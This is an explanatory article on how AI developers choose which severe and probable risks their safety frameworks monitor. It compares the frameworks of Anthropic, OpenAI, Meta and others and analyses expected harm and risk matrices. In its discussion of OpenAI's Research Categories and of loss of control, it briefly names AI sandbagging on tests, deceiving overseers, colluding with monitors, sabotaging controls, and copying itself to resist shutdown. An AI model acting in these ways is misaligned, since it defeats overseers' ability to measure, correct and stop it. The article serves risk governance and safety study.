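# How AI developers decide which severe and probable risks to monitor first

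## Safety frameworks and the choice of risk domains

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. A general-purpose model could contribute to many kinds of harm. It might help someone make a nerve agent, break into a power company's computers, mislead voters, discriminate against job applicants or act against its operators' instructions. Testing properly for even one of these takes specialist staff and purpose-built tests, and no developer can test for all of them with equal care. Each developer has to decide which harms to measure before a major release and which to leave to its ordinary policies.

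Developers record their choice of risks in a safety framework, a published policy on how the company identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ("frontier" models are the most advanced at a given time). Each framework lists a few risk domains, broad areas of possible harm that the developer will monitor, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

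Developers commonly cite severity as a reason for their choice of risk domains. Google DeepMind (2025), for instance, describes its framework as "designed to address risks in proportion to their severity". This states a preference, but outsiders cannot learn from it which scenarios the company compared, how severe and likely it judged each one to be, or how it ranked them, so the choice is hard to check.

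### From a harm scenario to a safeguard

A framework's treatment of a domain such as biological weapons starts with a harm scenario, a specific way an AI system could contribute to a harm. In a typical scenario from Meta's 2025 framework, a small group of people with low or moderate skill becomes able to carry out complex chemical and biological work. The research organisation METR reproduces this scenario in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

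Analysts then turn the scenario into a risk model, a chain of steps that leads from something the AI model can do to the harm. (OpenAI and Meta say "threat model" or "threat scenario".) *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes the method. Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask where an AI model would help the attacker, or they can start with what models can do and project how someone might misuse them. Good work combines the two approaches and draws on forecasting studies, expert surveys, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies. The finished chain identifies the tasks an attacker must complete, the model abilities that would help and the other tools the attacker would need.

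Once the chain is clear, the developer can set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework requires further safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and it measures the help against what the same person could do with the tools available in 2021.

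Developers then run evaluations, which are tests of a model's abilities, to see where it stands relative to the threshold. According to METR, Anthropic tested how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how well it answered a public set of biology questions. If the results reach the threshold, the developer has to act, for example by guarding the model's weights (the numerical parameters that a thief could copy) more closely, restricting what users can do with the model, or holding back the release.

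Researchers call this arrangement an if-then commitment, and it has affected how companies release models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the danger existed, but they had written down beforehand what they would do in case of doubt.

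### A domain left off the list

All of this depends on the framework including the domain. OpenAI monitors cybersecurity, so it already had a "Critical" threshold for that domain when it built a model called Astra. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model had met this threshold because, given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing it from step to step. That finding made stronger safeguards mandatory under OpenAI's rules.

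Suppose another company builds an equally capable model, but its framework covers only biological weapons and loss of control. Its engineers may well notice that the model is good at hacking, but the company has not defined how much hacking ability is too much. The framework doesn't require staff to test for this ability before release, or the company to add safeguards, however alarming the results.

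A company can restrict a model because of a risk that its main safety framework leaves out. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, compares nine companies on evidence up to June 2026. It reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for weapons, sabotage and automated research but not for cyber offence, which Anthropic covers in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. In the same period, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and the institute lists it among the systems that their developers considered too consequential to release without robust restrictions. When a company leaves a domain out of its main framework, however, it makes no prior commitment there that outsiders could accuse it of breaking.

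### Choosing a domain and setting its threshold

A safety framework identifies the risk domains a developer will monitor and sets a threshold for how much capability in each is too much. Companies that choose the same domains often set different thresholds, but the two decisions are easy to confuse because frameworks present them in the same table.

Companies that all monitor chemical and biological weapons set different thresholds for them, so a model could cross one company's threshold and stay below another's. In the version of its policy in force in 2025, Anthropic set the threshold at significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Microsoft's "High" level covers helping a medium-skilled person with a known threat or a doctoral-level expert with a novel one. Amazon counts only the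 help a model gives beyond publicly available research and existing tools, so its baseline moves every year, while OpenAI's is fixed at 2021.

Once a model has crossed its capability threshold, the developer must decide whether the safeguards in place make it acceptable to release the model or train it further. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as a second type of threshold. Like the capability threshold, it arises only for domains that the developer has already chosen.

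For the choice of domain itself, the Forum gives four features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework:

- The AI model adds to the danger, and is more than an equal substitute for a search engine or some other existing tool.
- The harm could be severe and large in scale. The Forum mentions economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
- A credible pathway leads to it. A pathway can be credible and still unlikely, and the Forum accepts some low-probability scenarios because they would be catastrophic.
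- The harm could arrive at once, or be irreversible, which leaves little time to react.

These features explain why frameworks are short. Many developers already have broader policies for ordinary AI risks, and the framework adds a layer for cases where waiting to learn from accidents would be too dangerous. However, the features do not rank the domains. Two domains may have all four, and a developer with one spare testing team would still have to choose between them on some other basis.

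A mistaken choice of domain is also harder to correct than a mistaken threshold. A company that sets its cyber threshold too high still runs cyber tests, so its staff can see the scores rise and lower the threshold, but a company that leaves cyber out may have no scores to watch. Some developers have planned for this. Google DeepMind commits to keep assessing whether severe risks may arise in other domains, and OpenAI keeps a list of Research Categories, which it only studies for now, alongside the Tracked Categories that it measures at each covered deployment. Such provisions are weak across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI and scored most of them near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

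### The four domains that recur

Almost every framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in some form. The fear is that a model could let a small group with few resources do what only well-funded states could do before, by supplying specialist knowledge or improving production methods. Companies differ in which of these risks they track. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risks and keeps nuclear and radiological risks in its Research Categories.

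Cyber offence means using AI to find vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them or carry out attacks, especially on critical infrastructure. One attack could disrupt several essential services at once.

Loss of control covers AI systems that act against human intentions and that people may be unable to correct or stop. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this risk is hard to assess because, unlike weapons and cyberattacks, it has no historical precedent and no established method of assessment. Automated AI research usually falls in the same category, because systems that speed up their own improvement could outrun human oversight and leave less time to deal with every other risk. Developers divide the category differently. OpenAI tracks "AI self-improvement" and studies long-range autonomy without tracking it, while Anthropic has separate thresholds for sabotage and automated research.

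Harmful manipulation is the use of AI to change beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, for example in an election. It is the least settled of the four domains. In December 2025 METR found that only two companies, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, listed it as a threat model. Yet the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories always to identify four risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company wrote with specific regulatory obligations in mind, has risk tiers for the same four, but OpenAI's first framework does not include manipulation as a risk domain.

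Most frameworks call for monitoring only a few risk domains. SaferAI counts two to four in nine of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed. A tally of METR's table gives two to four in eleven of twelve, and five in Google DeepMind's. These counts depend on how finely the domains are divided, since xAI's single entry for "malicious use" covers both CBRN and cyber weapons, but the number is small either way. Bengio and colleagues report that most frameworks concentrate on CBRN threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. A minority add domains such as unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. Unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery get less attention, although the latter already has documented victims.

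### Where frameworks came from and who has one

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed late in the year with a trial version built on evaluations in several "Tracked Risk Categories". At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. OpenAI issued its second version in April 2025, and during that year several developers added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) or autonomous replication. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in February 2026, version 3.3 in May and version 3.4 after that. Meta's framework had covered only cyber, chemical and biological risks until April 2026, when Meta added loss of control. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety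 rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework again in August. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models.

Twelve developers had published frameworks by December 2025. The table lists the risk domains in each company's main framework. The first five rows follow the Future of Life Institute's comparison from mid-2026. The other seven follow METR's list from December 2025, so some of those seven may have changed since.

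| Developer | Framework | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 | CBRN weapons; sabotage; automated research |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and alignment |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological; loss of control |
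| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use; loss of control |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN; cyber; automated AI research |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN; cyber; advanced autonomy |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | CBRN; cyber; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Cyber; automated AI research; autonomous replication; biological weapons |
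| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Biological threats; cyber |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Loss of control; misuse |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Malicious use; harmful outputs |

The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from four large developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed no framework for six signatories of the Seoul commitments: Mistral, 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have signed a Chinese industry pledge to strengthen their assessment of misuse "in frontier fields". But neither they nor Mistral have published their own account of which risk domains they monitor, so outsiders cannot examine their choices.

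## Severity, probability and how they combine

To choose which risk domains to monitor first, a developer must compare how severe and how likely their harm scenarios are. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) advises developers to prioritize the risk models that represent "the most severe and probable potential harms". But the most severe scenarios are often among the least likely, and a developer then needs a rule for weighing severity against probability.

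### Defining the two quantities

Severity is how much harm a scenario would do if it happened. Developers state it in deaths, sometimes counting serious injuries too, or in money. Severity doesn't depend on probability, so a pandemic that would kill a million people is equally severe whether it is likely or nearly impossible.

Probability is how likely the scenario is, and a bare percentage does not define it. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that an AI model helps someone damage a power grid at 10%. Four details are missing:

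- The period. A 10% chance per year adds up to about 65% over a decade.
- The actor. A model may help a criminal gang a great deal and an intelligence service hardly at all.
- The safeguards. The estimate could describe a model that refuses to write attack code or one that writes it on request.
- The baseline. If attackers already had an 8% chance of damaging the grid with older tools, the model has added only two percentage points.

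Even careful statements of probability tend to omit a detail, such as the actor or the period. Campos and colleagues suggest that a developer might accept no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables an actor to damage critical infrastructure. This example gives a period but doesn't specify the actor. In another of their examples, experts work out which hacking tasks a model would have to master to add ten percentage points to a cybercrime group's chance of getting malware into a large American company in the S&P 500 index. That example includes an actor, a target and a comparison with the world without the model, but no period. Campos and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where the American regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

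The state of the safeguards matters most for setting priorities. Unmitigated risk is the risk if the developer took no measures against it, and residual risk is what remains once those measures are in place. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI considers residual risk when deciding whether to release a model, evaluating how likely severe harm is in actual deployment given its safeguards. That makes sense because the public will use the model with its safeguards on.

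Residual risk is the wrong quantity for deciding where the safeguards should go. Suppose a biological scenario would kill 1,000 people a year on average without safeguards and ten with them, while a cyber scenario that nobody has guarded against would kill 400. By residual risk, cyber comes first by a wide margin. A company that moved its specialists from biology to cyber for that reason would be dismantling the very protection that made biology look minor. By unmitigated risk, biology stays at the top for as long as the underlying danger does. (Residual risk can still help a company decide where its next hour of work would do the most good.)

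An estimate of unmitigated risk excludes only the developer's own safeguards and still counts defences maintained by others. For example, xAI (2025) concludes that its models do not substantially increase the likelihood of nuclear or radiological misuse, partly because strict controls on nuclear material would stop people from acting on what they learned. Those controls would remain if xAI removed all its filters, so they belong in the estimate.

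### Severity bars

Some developers publish a severity bar, the minimum harm a scenario must involve for their framework to consider it. OpenAI sets its bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. In August 2025, xAI (2025) set a much lower bar of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure.

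If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 20 times as high as xAI's in people and 200 times as high in money. xAI's threshold equates one death with $10 million, while OpenAI's, read this way, equates one death or grave injury with $100 million. Neither company offers its figure as the value of a life, but ranking a deadly scenario against an expensive one requires an exchange rate between lives and dollars, and a different rate can change which scenario ranks higher.

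Developers also change their severity thresholds. In December 2025 xAI replaced its threshold with the one in California's legal definition of catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect in June mentions "significance and severity thresholds" but gives no numbers for them.

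OpenAI now has two severity thresholds. Its regulatory document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The *Preparedness Framework* keeps the higher threshold for what the company regards as the most serious risks, at least until it finishes the rewrite that Constantin reported. A scenario with 500 deaths would meet only the lower threshold.

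A severity threshold determines which scenarios qualify but does not rank them. An attack that would kill 3,000 people and one that would kill 3 million both meet OpenAI's threshold. A severity threshold also does not account for likelihood. OpenAI addresses plausibility in a separate condition, while xAI, in its August wording, required a "foreseeable and non-trivial" risk without specifying a probability.

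A severity threshold can exclude a harm that matters more than some of the harms it includes. Suppose a certain kind of AI-assisted attack kills 40 people each time and happens 25 times a year. It kills 1,000 people a year, but a threshold of 50 deaths per incident would exclude it.

### Expected harm

The standard way to combine severity and probability is to multiply them. If *p* is the probability of a scenario in a year and *s* is the number of deaths it would cause, its expected harm is *p* × *s*, the average number of deaths per year over a very long run of similar years. Campos and colleagues prefer to state acceptable risk as this product per unit of time.

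This example uses three invented scenarios. A is an engineered pandemic, B is a cyberattack that blacks out a cold region in winter, and C is a chemical attack on a city. All the figures describe unmitigated risk, and they illustrate the arithmetic rather than estimate real dangers.

| Scenario | Probability per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
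| B | 20% | 2,000 | 400 |
| C | 5% | 12,000 | 600 |

All three risks pass both OpenAI's bar and xAI's. A is the most severe and B is the most probable, so advice to favour the most severe and probable risks does not determine their order. Multiplying severity by probability puts them in the order A, C, B.

But A's first place depends on the estimate that a pandemic has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, or once in 1,000 years. If the probability could be anywhere from 0.001% to 1%, A's expected toll ranges from 10 to 10,000 deaths a year, and it could rank last or first. A falls behind C if its probability is below 0.06%, and behind B if it is below 0.04%, or once in 2,500 years.

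A decade without such a pandemic would be almost no evidence about whether its annual probability is 0.1% or 0.04%, because the chance of ten years without one is 99.0% in the first case and 99.6% in the second. For B, an annual probability of 20% leaves only about an 11% chance of ten years without an event, so a decade without one would be a good reason to lower the estimate. Analysts can use this kind of experience to correct mistakes about common harms, but mistakes about the rare, enormous harms that affect the ranking most can persist until the event itself.

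xAI faces this problem. It says it estimates the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but also that the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios are hard to predict. In the same sentence, it promises significant efforts against "the most likely of these risks". Publishing a range for each scenario, and the ranking positions that range allows, would be more informative. In the example above, this would show that A's rank is highly uncertain.

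The order also depends on how finely the analysts divide the scenarios. If they split A into ten pandemics, one per pathogen, each with a probability of 0.01%, then each has an expected toll of 100 and ranks below B and C, although the total danger is unchanged. A developer choosing between risk domains should therefore add up the expected tolls within each domain before comparing them.

### Risk matrices

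Many organisations are reluctant to give a probability as a number like 0.1%, so they use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part Three)* (Rass, 2017) describes how analysts using ISO/IEC 27005, an international standard for information security, number the bands and multiply the two numbers to get a risk score. Among AI developers, NVIDIA also scores risks with a formula.

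The grid below divides annual probability at 1% and 10%, and deaths at 10,000 and 100,000. Each cell shows its score and any scenarios that fall in it.

| | Under 10,000 deaths (1) | 10,000 to 100,000 deaths (2) | Over 100,000 deaths (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% (3) | 3: B | 6 | 9 |
| 1% to 10% (2) | 2 | 4: C | 6 |
| Under 1% (1) | 1 | 2 | 3: A |

C now scores highest on the matrix with 4, and A and B tie at 3, though none of the estimates have changed. A still has more expected deaths than C, and two and a half times as many as B.

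The band numbers only show rank, so multiplying them is not the same as multiplying the quantities they stand for. Each band of deaths starts at ten times the level of the one before, but its number goes up by only one. With tenfold bands, adding the numbers would be more accurate, because multiplying quantities means adding their orders of magnitude. A, B and C would then all score 4, which is a fair result for such a coarse tool.

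The ranking also depends on where the cuts are placed. If the lower cut for deaths moves from 10,000 to 15,000, C drops a column, scores 2 and goes from first place to last. An article in JPT, a petroleum-engineering magazine, points out that there is no scientific method for choosing the ranges, and that many practitioners take them from their company's best-practice documents. In most of the published papers it examined, some red cells ("unacceptable") were less risky than some yellow ones ("monitor").

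These problems are examples of general results in Cox's (2008) mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. Organisations were using matrices for everything from terrorism to highway construction, with little research on whether they improved decisions. Cox found that a typical matrix can be used to correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%, because each cell covers a wide range. Scenarios in C's cell can have an expected toll of 100 to 10,000, and those in B's cell anything up to 10,000, so you can't tell from the cells alone which scenario is worse. Cox also showed that very different risks can get the same rating, as with A and B, and that a smaller risk can get the higher rating, as with C and A.

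Cox's most damaging result concerns hazards whose severity rises as their frequency falls. He used a two-by-two matrix that rates low-low cells "low" risk and mixed cells "medium", and supposed that frequency equals a constant minus severity. Let both run from 0 to 1, with the cuts at 0.5 and the constant at 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.1 then has frequency 0.65, so the matrix rates it medium, though the product of the two is only 0.065. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35, so the matrix rates it low, but its product is 0.14. Every medium hazard on that line has a smaller product than every low one. A manager who followed the ratings would do worse than one who tossed a coin, which is why Cox calls such matrices "worse than useless". This case is troubling for AI developers because the gravest scenarios in safety frameworks are often the least likely, as is true of A, B and C.

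Cox also proposed conditions that a reasonable matrix should meet. *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) gives them in a line each:

- Every risk in the top category should be quantitatively larger than every risk in the bottom one.
- Risks of equal size should have the same colour as far as possible.
- A small change in probability or impact should not move a risk straight from the bottom category to the top.

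The grid above fails the last condition if scores of 1 and 2 are green and scores of 6 and 9 are red. A scenario with a probability of 0.99% and 99,000 deaths scores 2, which is green. A scenario with a probability of 1.01% and 101,000 deaths scores 6, which is red, though expected deaths rise only from about 980 to 1,020.

Defenders of risk matrices mostly argue that they are practical. A matrix gives people in a workshop a common vocabulary, makes their priorities somewhat more consistent, produces a result in an afternoon and helps busy managers understand a complicated situation quickly. Some defenders add that the discussion can be more useful than the rating, and admit that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. A weaker defence is that such a widely accepted tool can't be wrong. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, counters this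 with cases of illogical rankings, including Cox's example of a US military standard whose matrix ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

The practical case for a matrix has some merit. If nobody can tell 0.04% from 0.1%, comparing expected tolls of 1,000 and 600 implies more precision than anyone has, and a grid at least looks rough. But a matrix hides uncertainty. Scenario A scores 3 whether its probability is 0.001% or 0.9%, although its expected toll would be 10 in the first case and 9,000 in the second. The same workshop could draw each scenario as a bar from its lowest to its highest plausible toll, which would give participants just as much to discuss without producing a misleading score.

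### Alternatives to multiplying

If probabilities are this unreliable, a developer could ignore them and deal with the worst case first, which gives the order A, C, B. Severity is often easier to estimate because it depends on things like the size of an exposed population, while the probability of an attack depends on the intentions of strangers. A society may also recover from many disasters like B but never fully from one like A. And attackers choose their methods, so a low probability today may only mean that nobody has tried yet. Rass accounts for this by treating all opponents as one adversary whose gains are the defender's losses, so the actual outcome can only be better than the assessment. He also keeps the whole spread of possible losses instead of the average, so A's one terrible year in a thousand would stay visible.

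OpenAI tests for biological capabilities ahead of chemical ones because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the biological results as indicators for both.

The main objection is that someone can always imagine a worse scenario. One that would kill eight billion people, with a probability of one in a billion per year, would rank above A although its expected toll is eight deaths a year. The obvious remedy is to ignore anything below some minimum probability. This requires probability estimates again, but less precise ones, since it's easier to judge whether a scenario is likelier than one in a million than whether its probability is closer to 0.04% or 0.1%.

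Another option is to keep the product of probability and severity but give extra weight to irreversible harm. Older industries became safer by learning from accidents. When an aircraft crashed, investigators found the cause and engineers fixed it. Stelling and colleagues point out that irreversible or global harms, such as an AI-enabled biological attack or the loss of control over autonomous systems, remove the chance to learn this way. They use this point to argue for identifying risks early, but it also supports giving such harms more weight than their death toll alone would. If A's probability is 0.03%, its expected death toll is 300 and it ranks last. Tripling that figure because a released pathogen cannot be recalled gives 900, which moves A to first.

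Nobody has a good way to derive the weight of three, and a developer that wants a certain order can pick a weight that produces it. The weight could also count the same harm twice. Death is irreversible in all three scenarios, and a proper severity estimate for A already includes the people who would die because nobody could recall the pathogen. The extra weight has to represent something the death toll leaves out, such as the lost chance to learn or the lasting damage to institutions.

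The last alternative is to give priority to the risks where early warning would change a developer's decision. A test prevents no harm if the developer would do the same thing whatever the result, but it can if a bad result would lead the developer to add safeguards or delay a release. A developer could score each scenario by multiplying its expected harm by the share of that harm that a warning would help to prevent.

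Using the original figures, suppose the company already applies its strictest biological safeguards to every model, so further tests would help prevent only 10% of the harm from A. A warning about C would lead the company to block certain chemistry requests, preventing half the harm. A warning about B would lead it to hold the model back while power companies repair their systems, preventing 90%. Testing would then save an average of 100 lives a year for A, 300 for C and 360 for B, the reverse of the order by expected deaths. A is still the largest risk, and the biological safeguards should stay, but B is the risk most worth monitoring.

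OpenAI argues that many harmful manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are best handled by measures like monitoring how people use a model after release, rather than by tests beforehand. That is a reason to spend less on pre-release tests for manipulation even if the risk is large.

A serious weakness of the rule is that its answer depends on what the developer is willing to do. A company that would release its model whatever the tests found could conclude that no risk is worth testing for. The rule also favours harms that already have good tests and ready remedies, so a danger nobody yet knows how to measure would stay at the bottom of the list, even though the lack of a test may be the best reason to start work on one. A developer that uses this rule should therefore publish its estimate of each risk separately from its estimate of how much a warning would help. Otherwise outsiders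 cannot tell whether a domain is missing from the list because the danger is small or because the company had no plan for it.

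## Tests for admitting a risk domain: OpenAI and Meta

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI closely monitors a risk domain only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI uses these five conditions to choose domains, rather than multiplying severity by probability.

The company applies these conditions as part of what it calls a holistic risk assessment, which draws on its own research and advice from academics, domain experts, the Frontier Model Forum and the US government. Even when it finds a real risk of severe harm, it says only that it "may" monitor the capability.

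### The five conditions

OpenAI counts a risk as plausible if it can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would lead to a severe harm. For example, a novice might use a model to fix problems in growing a known pathogen, then release the pathogen. This risk passes because each step leads to the next and the model helps with at least one of them. A fear that a model might somehow destroy a city fails if it comes with no explanation of how. OpenAI does not ask how probable the pathway is, so the condition excludes vague fears but very few improbable risks. A pathway with a one-in-a-million chance per year would still pass.

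A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Biological weapons meet this criterion because OpenAI's tests cover the sensitive information needed at five stages of making one: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI says it cannot fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, so they meet the criterion poorly. The framework's wording requires only that someone could construct a test. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets a stricter standard by describing the tracked domains as areas where OpenAI already has "mature evaluations". A risk that nobody can measure today, but that a year's work would make measurable, would meet the framework's standard but not the announcement's.

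A domain is severe if at least one plausible threat model within it reaches OpenAI's severity bar, even if every other threat in it is minor. Biology passes because OpenAI thinks a new agent as lethal and transmissible as the worst known ones could kill millions. Tax cheating aided by an AI model would fail if it cost a few billion dollars, because the bar for economic damage is hundreds of billions.

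An outcome is "net new" if nobody could bring it about, as described, with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline. The description includes the scale of the attack, the type of attacker and the cost. Nerve-agent attacks have happened before, but one by a person with only basic technical training would be net new. A government laboratory that asks a model for a recipe it already has would not meet the condition, because it gains nothing new. Including cost makes the condition much easier to meet. Read literally, the condition treats an attack that used to cost $10 million and now costs $1 million as a different outcome, even with the same attacker and victims.

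The last condition is that people must feel the severe harms as soon as the outcome happens, or the harms must be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. A cyberattack that cuts power to a region's hospitals meets this condition because the harm is immediate. An epidemic may take months to do its damage, but it meets the condition if nobody has a way to stop it. Job losses that build up over years in one profession would probably not meet it, because governments have time to respond.

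### Tracked and Research Categories

A capability that meets all five conditions becomes a Tracked Category. OpenAI measures it at every covered deployment. These deployments include each frontier model it plans to release and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff will use that agent. OpenAI also sets capability thresholds for the category and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses them.

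Research Categories are for capabilities that fail the test but could still contribute to severe harm. Some need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others could cause harm indirectly, by weakening the safeguards against the tracked risks. OpenAI promises to develop threat models for these capabilities, work on better ways to measure them, and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. It also lists a potential response for each.

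| Research Category | What the model could do | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is at High or Critical in any tracked domain |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in tests than in real use | Find a test method that overcomes it, or assume a conservative upper bound on ability |
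| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive overseers, collude with monitoring models or sabotage controls | Require safeguards that hold up against this behaviour |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone create a radiological threat or obtain a nuclear one | Heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government |

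OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders from across the company, reviews and approves the threat model for each Tracked Category. It also receives periodic reviews of the Research Categories and judges whether the evidence justifies recommending a change to the framework. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, makes the final decision on their recommendations, and can act without them. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside experts may advise at several points but have no vote.

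Even when a good test for a domain appears, the domain moves up only if somebody proposes the change and OpenAI's leadership accepts it. OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year but sets no deadline for deciding the status of any particular Research Category.

Most of the changes OpenAI made in April 2025 lowered a risk's status. It split up an older category called model autonomy, keeping AI self-improvement as a tracked domain and making long-range autonomy and autonomous replication Research Categories. It also made nuclear and radiological risks a Research Category and removed persuasion from the framework. The blogger thezvi complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risk areas. By mid-2026 the company was still tracking the same three domains.

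### Applying the test to three domains

OpenAI does not go through its domains condition by condition, but it gives enough reasons to reconstruct much of the argument.

Biological weapons fit the test well. AI could help novices make known agents, which would make terrorist attacks more frequent, or help experts make new ones. Evaluations exist for each stage of the work. The toll could be in the millions, a novice could not have made such a weapon with the tools of 2021, and OpenAI thinks society has few defences against a new agent.

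The case for including chemical weapons is less clear. OpenAI does not present a chemical scenario that meets its severity threshold, and its rules don't require one. It treats biological and chemical capabilities as one category, and a category counts as severe if any plausible threat model in it is severe enough. Chemical capabilities can therefore qualify because of biological threats alone. How a company groups risks into domains can matter as much as the conditions it applies to them. If OpenAI had kept all four CBRN risks in one category, as Amazon and Microsoft do, nuclear weapons could have stayed on its tracked list in the same way.

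OpenAI explicitly says that the risk from AI self-improvement is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. It worries about a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be "hard-to-track" and have harmful consequences that are hard to predict. This worry is reasonable, but it fits awkwardly with a test that requires measurements closely tied to a severe harm.

OpenAI measures self-improvement by the speed of research. A model reaches "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Under one of two definitions, a model reaches "Critical" if it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. The harm from faster research is indirect and comes later, when new abilities appear more quickly than the company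 can find and control their risks. That sounds a lot like OpenAI's description of some Research Categories, which pose no direct risk but could undermine the safeguards against other risks. OpenAI may well be right to track self-improvement, but the five conditions alone do not require it.

Nuclear weapons are at least as severe a risk as anything on the tracked list. OpenAI demoted them because the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified, and an attacker would also need fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics. The secrecy affects whether the risk is measurable, but the physical obstacles mostly affect how likely an attack is to succeed, and probability is not one of the five conditions. OpenAI may have meant that these obstacles break the causal pathway, or that AI would add little to it, but it does not say which condition nuclear weapons fail.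 An unstated judgement about probability seems to have influenced the decision.

### Meta's route from outcomes to scenarios

OpenAI credits Meta's framework with partly informing its conditions, but Meta started from the harm. For its 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta listed catastrophic outcomes that could result directly from developing or releasing a frontier model. It worked out threat scenarios for each outcome, considering state and non-state attackers and separating high-skilled from low-skilled ones. Then it identified the key capabilities that would let an attacker carry out each scenario. It based its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario.

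According to Wccftech's *Meta Frontier AI Framework mentions the development of highly risky AI models*, Meta calls this an "outcomes-led approach" and plans to simulate whether a model would uniquely enable the scenarios. In one scenario, for example, a small group with modest skills becomes able to do complex chemical and biological work. Meta would test whether the model made this possible and which of its abilities were responsible.

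Meta's "uniquely enable" resembles OpenAI's "net new", but the two criteria can lead to different results. OpenAI compares a world with frontier AI to one without it, while Meta's phrase, taken literally, concerns a single model. If three companies release models that give a novice the same dangerous help, the outcome is still net new by OpenAI's definition, but none of the models uniquely enables it.

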